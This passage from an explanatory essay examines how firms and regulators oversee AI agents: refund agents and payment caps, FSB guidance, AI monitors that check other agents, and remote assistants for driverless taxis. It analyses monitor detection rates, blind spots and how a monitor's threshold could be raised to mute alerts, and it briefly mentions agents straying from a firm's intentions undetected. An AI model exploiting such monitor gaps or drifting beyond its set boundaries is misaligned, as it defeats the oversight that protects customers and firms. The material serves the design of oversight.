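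So the retailer's head of customer operations has to explain the limits, the staffing and the losses he was prepared to accept, but not why an agent paid a particular refund at 3:15 on Tuesday. With a £50 limit and one controller sampling at random, he could tell the board before launch, "If a fault appears, we should expect about 80 bad payments before we catch it, so we might lose £4,000." The board can accept that figure or ask him to reduce it. If the agent loses £48,000, he has to explain why his estimate was so far out.

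This is a better answer to Green than a rule that someone must look at every output, because others can test its claim. It also places responsibility on a person who chose the arrangement. But it has three weaknesses.

First, the owner can become a crumple zone, blamed for failures he couldn't control. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from finance and technology companies note that firms may have little control over their suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. If a supplier replaces the model overnight and refund errors triple, the head of customer operations can fairly answer for signing the supplier's contract and for how quickly he stopped the agent, but not for a change he couldn't see or delay. Before accepting the role, he should insist on notice of updates and the power to stop the agent.

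Second, the process he described to the board may change. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that what an agent does and can do may change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An estimate of 80 bad payments is of little use if someone has since connected the agent to a second payment system.

Third, it does little for the individual customer. If an agent wrongly refuses her £40, she needs a person who can look at her case and pay her, even if the overall error rate is within the limit.

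British financial firms have limited experience with agents that act without a person checking each action. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, and it will require firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports should eventually show whether process owners catch faults early.

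### Giving people fewer actions to check

The FSB still wants human approval. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), its draft guidance in June warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published on 15 October, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", the idea JPMorganChase had warned against, because agents don't reason like people.

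#### Slowing the agents down

The retailer could slow its agents. By the formula above, halving their speed would halve the number of bad actions they take before the controller catches one, from 80 to 40. But she could check every action only if the forty agents together took no more than 30 an hour, half of what one agent does now. At that rate, the retailer would gain little over having her decide the refunds herself.

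A cap on total payments is usually more practical, because it limits the loss without slowing ordinary work. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80.2% considered automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy to be critical or highly critical. Practitioners they interviewed said deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and decision. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and benefits if buyers share these concerns.

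Some risks are too large for one company's cap to contain. If many trading agents react to the same event in the same way, each may stay within its own limits while together they push prices down. Breeden suggested considering guardrails that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. But members of the Bank's consortium worried that a kill switch for an AI system might also block payments across the financial system. They also noted that agents may act too fast for the usual chain of escalation. A market-wide stop therefore needs a trigger that works without a meeting, and somebody has to decide beforehand which services must keep running.

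#### Saving review for what nobody can undo

The retailer could follow Shi and DiFranzo's advice and have its controllers check only actions that are hard to reverse. If 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, they would take about 19 such actions an hour, and one controller could check them all in 38 minutes. If the share were 5%, there would be 120 an hour, and the retailer would need four controllers.

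Someone also has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, and an action can be reversible in theory but not in practice. The retailer can ask customers to return overpaid refunds, but most may ignore the request. Small, reversible losses can also add up over a month, as they did for Claude's vending machine.

The FSB's draft recommended human approval above a set value, or authorisation by two people, for agents that carry out financial transactions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB also wanted firms to restrict agents' access to payment systems and record every agent transaction.

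#### Approving rules instead of actions

People can also approve the rules an agent follows. The FSB's draft describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. A team that could never read 80 million signals can still read a few dozen rules, test them on last month's transactions and reject those that would block honest customers.

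According to The Asian Banker, the system helped the bank reduce fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. Other changes during that year may account for some of the drop. This method works only when someone can write the decision down as a rule. The retailer could approve "refund the full price if the warehouse confirms the goods came back", but it would struggle to write a rule for deciding whether an angry customer is telling the truth.

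### Who answers for the monitor?

The FSB expects companies to use AI to monitor AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and the FSB accepted in its draft that people can't follow them all in real time. It therefore favoured having people set the agent's boundaries and having AI systems alert them when the agent crosses those boundaries or its performance falls. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are trying out similar tools, which their international body calls "AI as a judge".

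A monitor could help the controller a great deal. Suppose it reads all 2,400 actions an hour, flags 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

| | Random sample | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the controller reviews each hour | 30 | About 26 |
| Faulty actions among them | 0.03 | About 2.2 |
| Faulty actions that never reach her | About 2.4 | About 0.2 |

She would see about 70 times as many faulty actions for slightly less work. But only one flag in 12 would point to a faulty action, so she might start dismissing flags. And if the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of sound actions, she would receive over 120 flags an hour, four times as many as she could check.

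One experiment suggests that people and monitors can complement each other. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The reviewers helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is a different skill from noticing what the monitor missed.

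The controller can't realistically find those misses by sampling. At the rates above, about one in 10,000 of the actions the monitor passes is faulty. If she used her four spare reviews an hour on these actions, she would find a faulty one about every 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. So the retailer has to plant faults to learn whether the monitor works, including some that the agent's own model tends to miss.

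Public documents rarely show how independent these checks are. Of the 63 that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, only four clearly showed that whatever validated an agent's work was independent of the agent.

The Asian Banker reports that under the FSB's draft, institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. It would be sensible to give the monitor its own entry in the register and an owner outside the department that runs the agents. Otherwise the head of customer operations could raise the monitor's threshold to get fewer alerts. The monitor's owner would answer for its tests and settings, while the head of customer operations would still answer for relying on it. If the monitor stops working, the agents should stop making payments until it works again.

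A second monitor could watch the first, and a third the second, but the same question would apply to each. At some point a person has to look at the test results and decide that they are good enough.

### One person and forty driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies already have one person cover many cars. When a taxi meets something it can't interpret, such as a police officer waving it through a red light, it can ask a remote assistant for help. She looks at its camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a route, but the car usually keeps driving itself. She isn't expected to watch it between requests.

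Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help about 3% of the time. The Chinese transport ministry's 2023 guidelines require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.

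These ratios mean little without knowing how often cars ask for help. If each of Waymo's assistants handles one request at a time, 70 of them can keep up if no more than 2.3% of the 3,000 cars need help at once. At Cruise's 3%, 90 cars would need help at once, so Waymo's cars must ask less often, need help for less time or sometimes wait.

Averages are also a poor guide when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo had enough assistants for an ordinary Saturday, but not for requests from hundreds of cars at once. Some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions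 that day.

A retailer could have the same trouble if a courier lost a lorry full of parcels and thousands of customers complained in one morning. It should have enough staff to handle a bad hour and decide what the agents will do while they wait for a person. Holding a refund for a few hours is fairly harmless, but a taxi that stops at a junction may block an ambulance.

The arrangement also depends on the car requesting help when it needs it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. An assistant who waits for requests can help when the car signals uncertainty, but she won't see a violation that the car fails to detect. To catch those errors, a company needs monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent to flag them.

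Even when a self-driving car requests human help, the person may be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted an assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its signals were on.

Regulators have mostly avoided making the person assisting a driverless car answer for how it drives. Germany requires a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. Since July 2026, police in California have been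 able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The state also requires manufacturers to keep a telephone line open for the emergency services.

These rules apply the regulators' idea of answering for the whole process. They make it harder for a company to leave the blame with the nearest human, though it can still discipline that person. In the Austin case, Waymo could fairly ask the assistant why she answered no. It should also find out how clearly she could see the signals, how long she had to decide and how many other cars were waiting for her.
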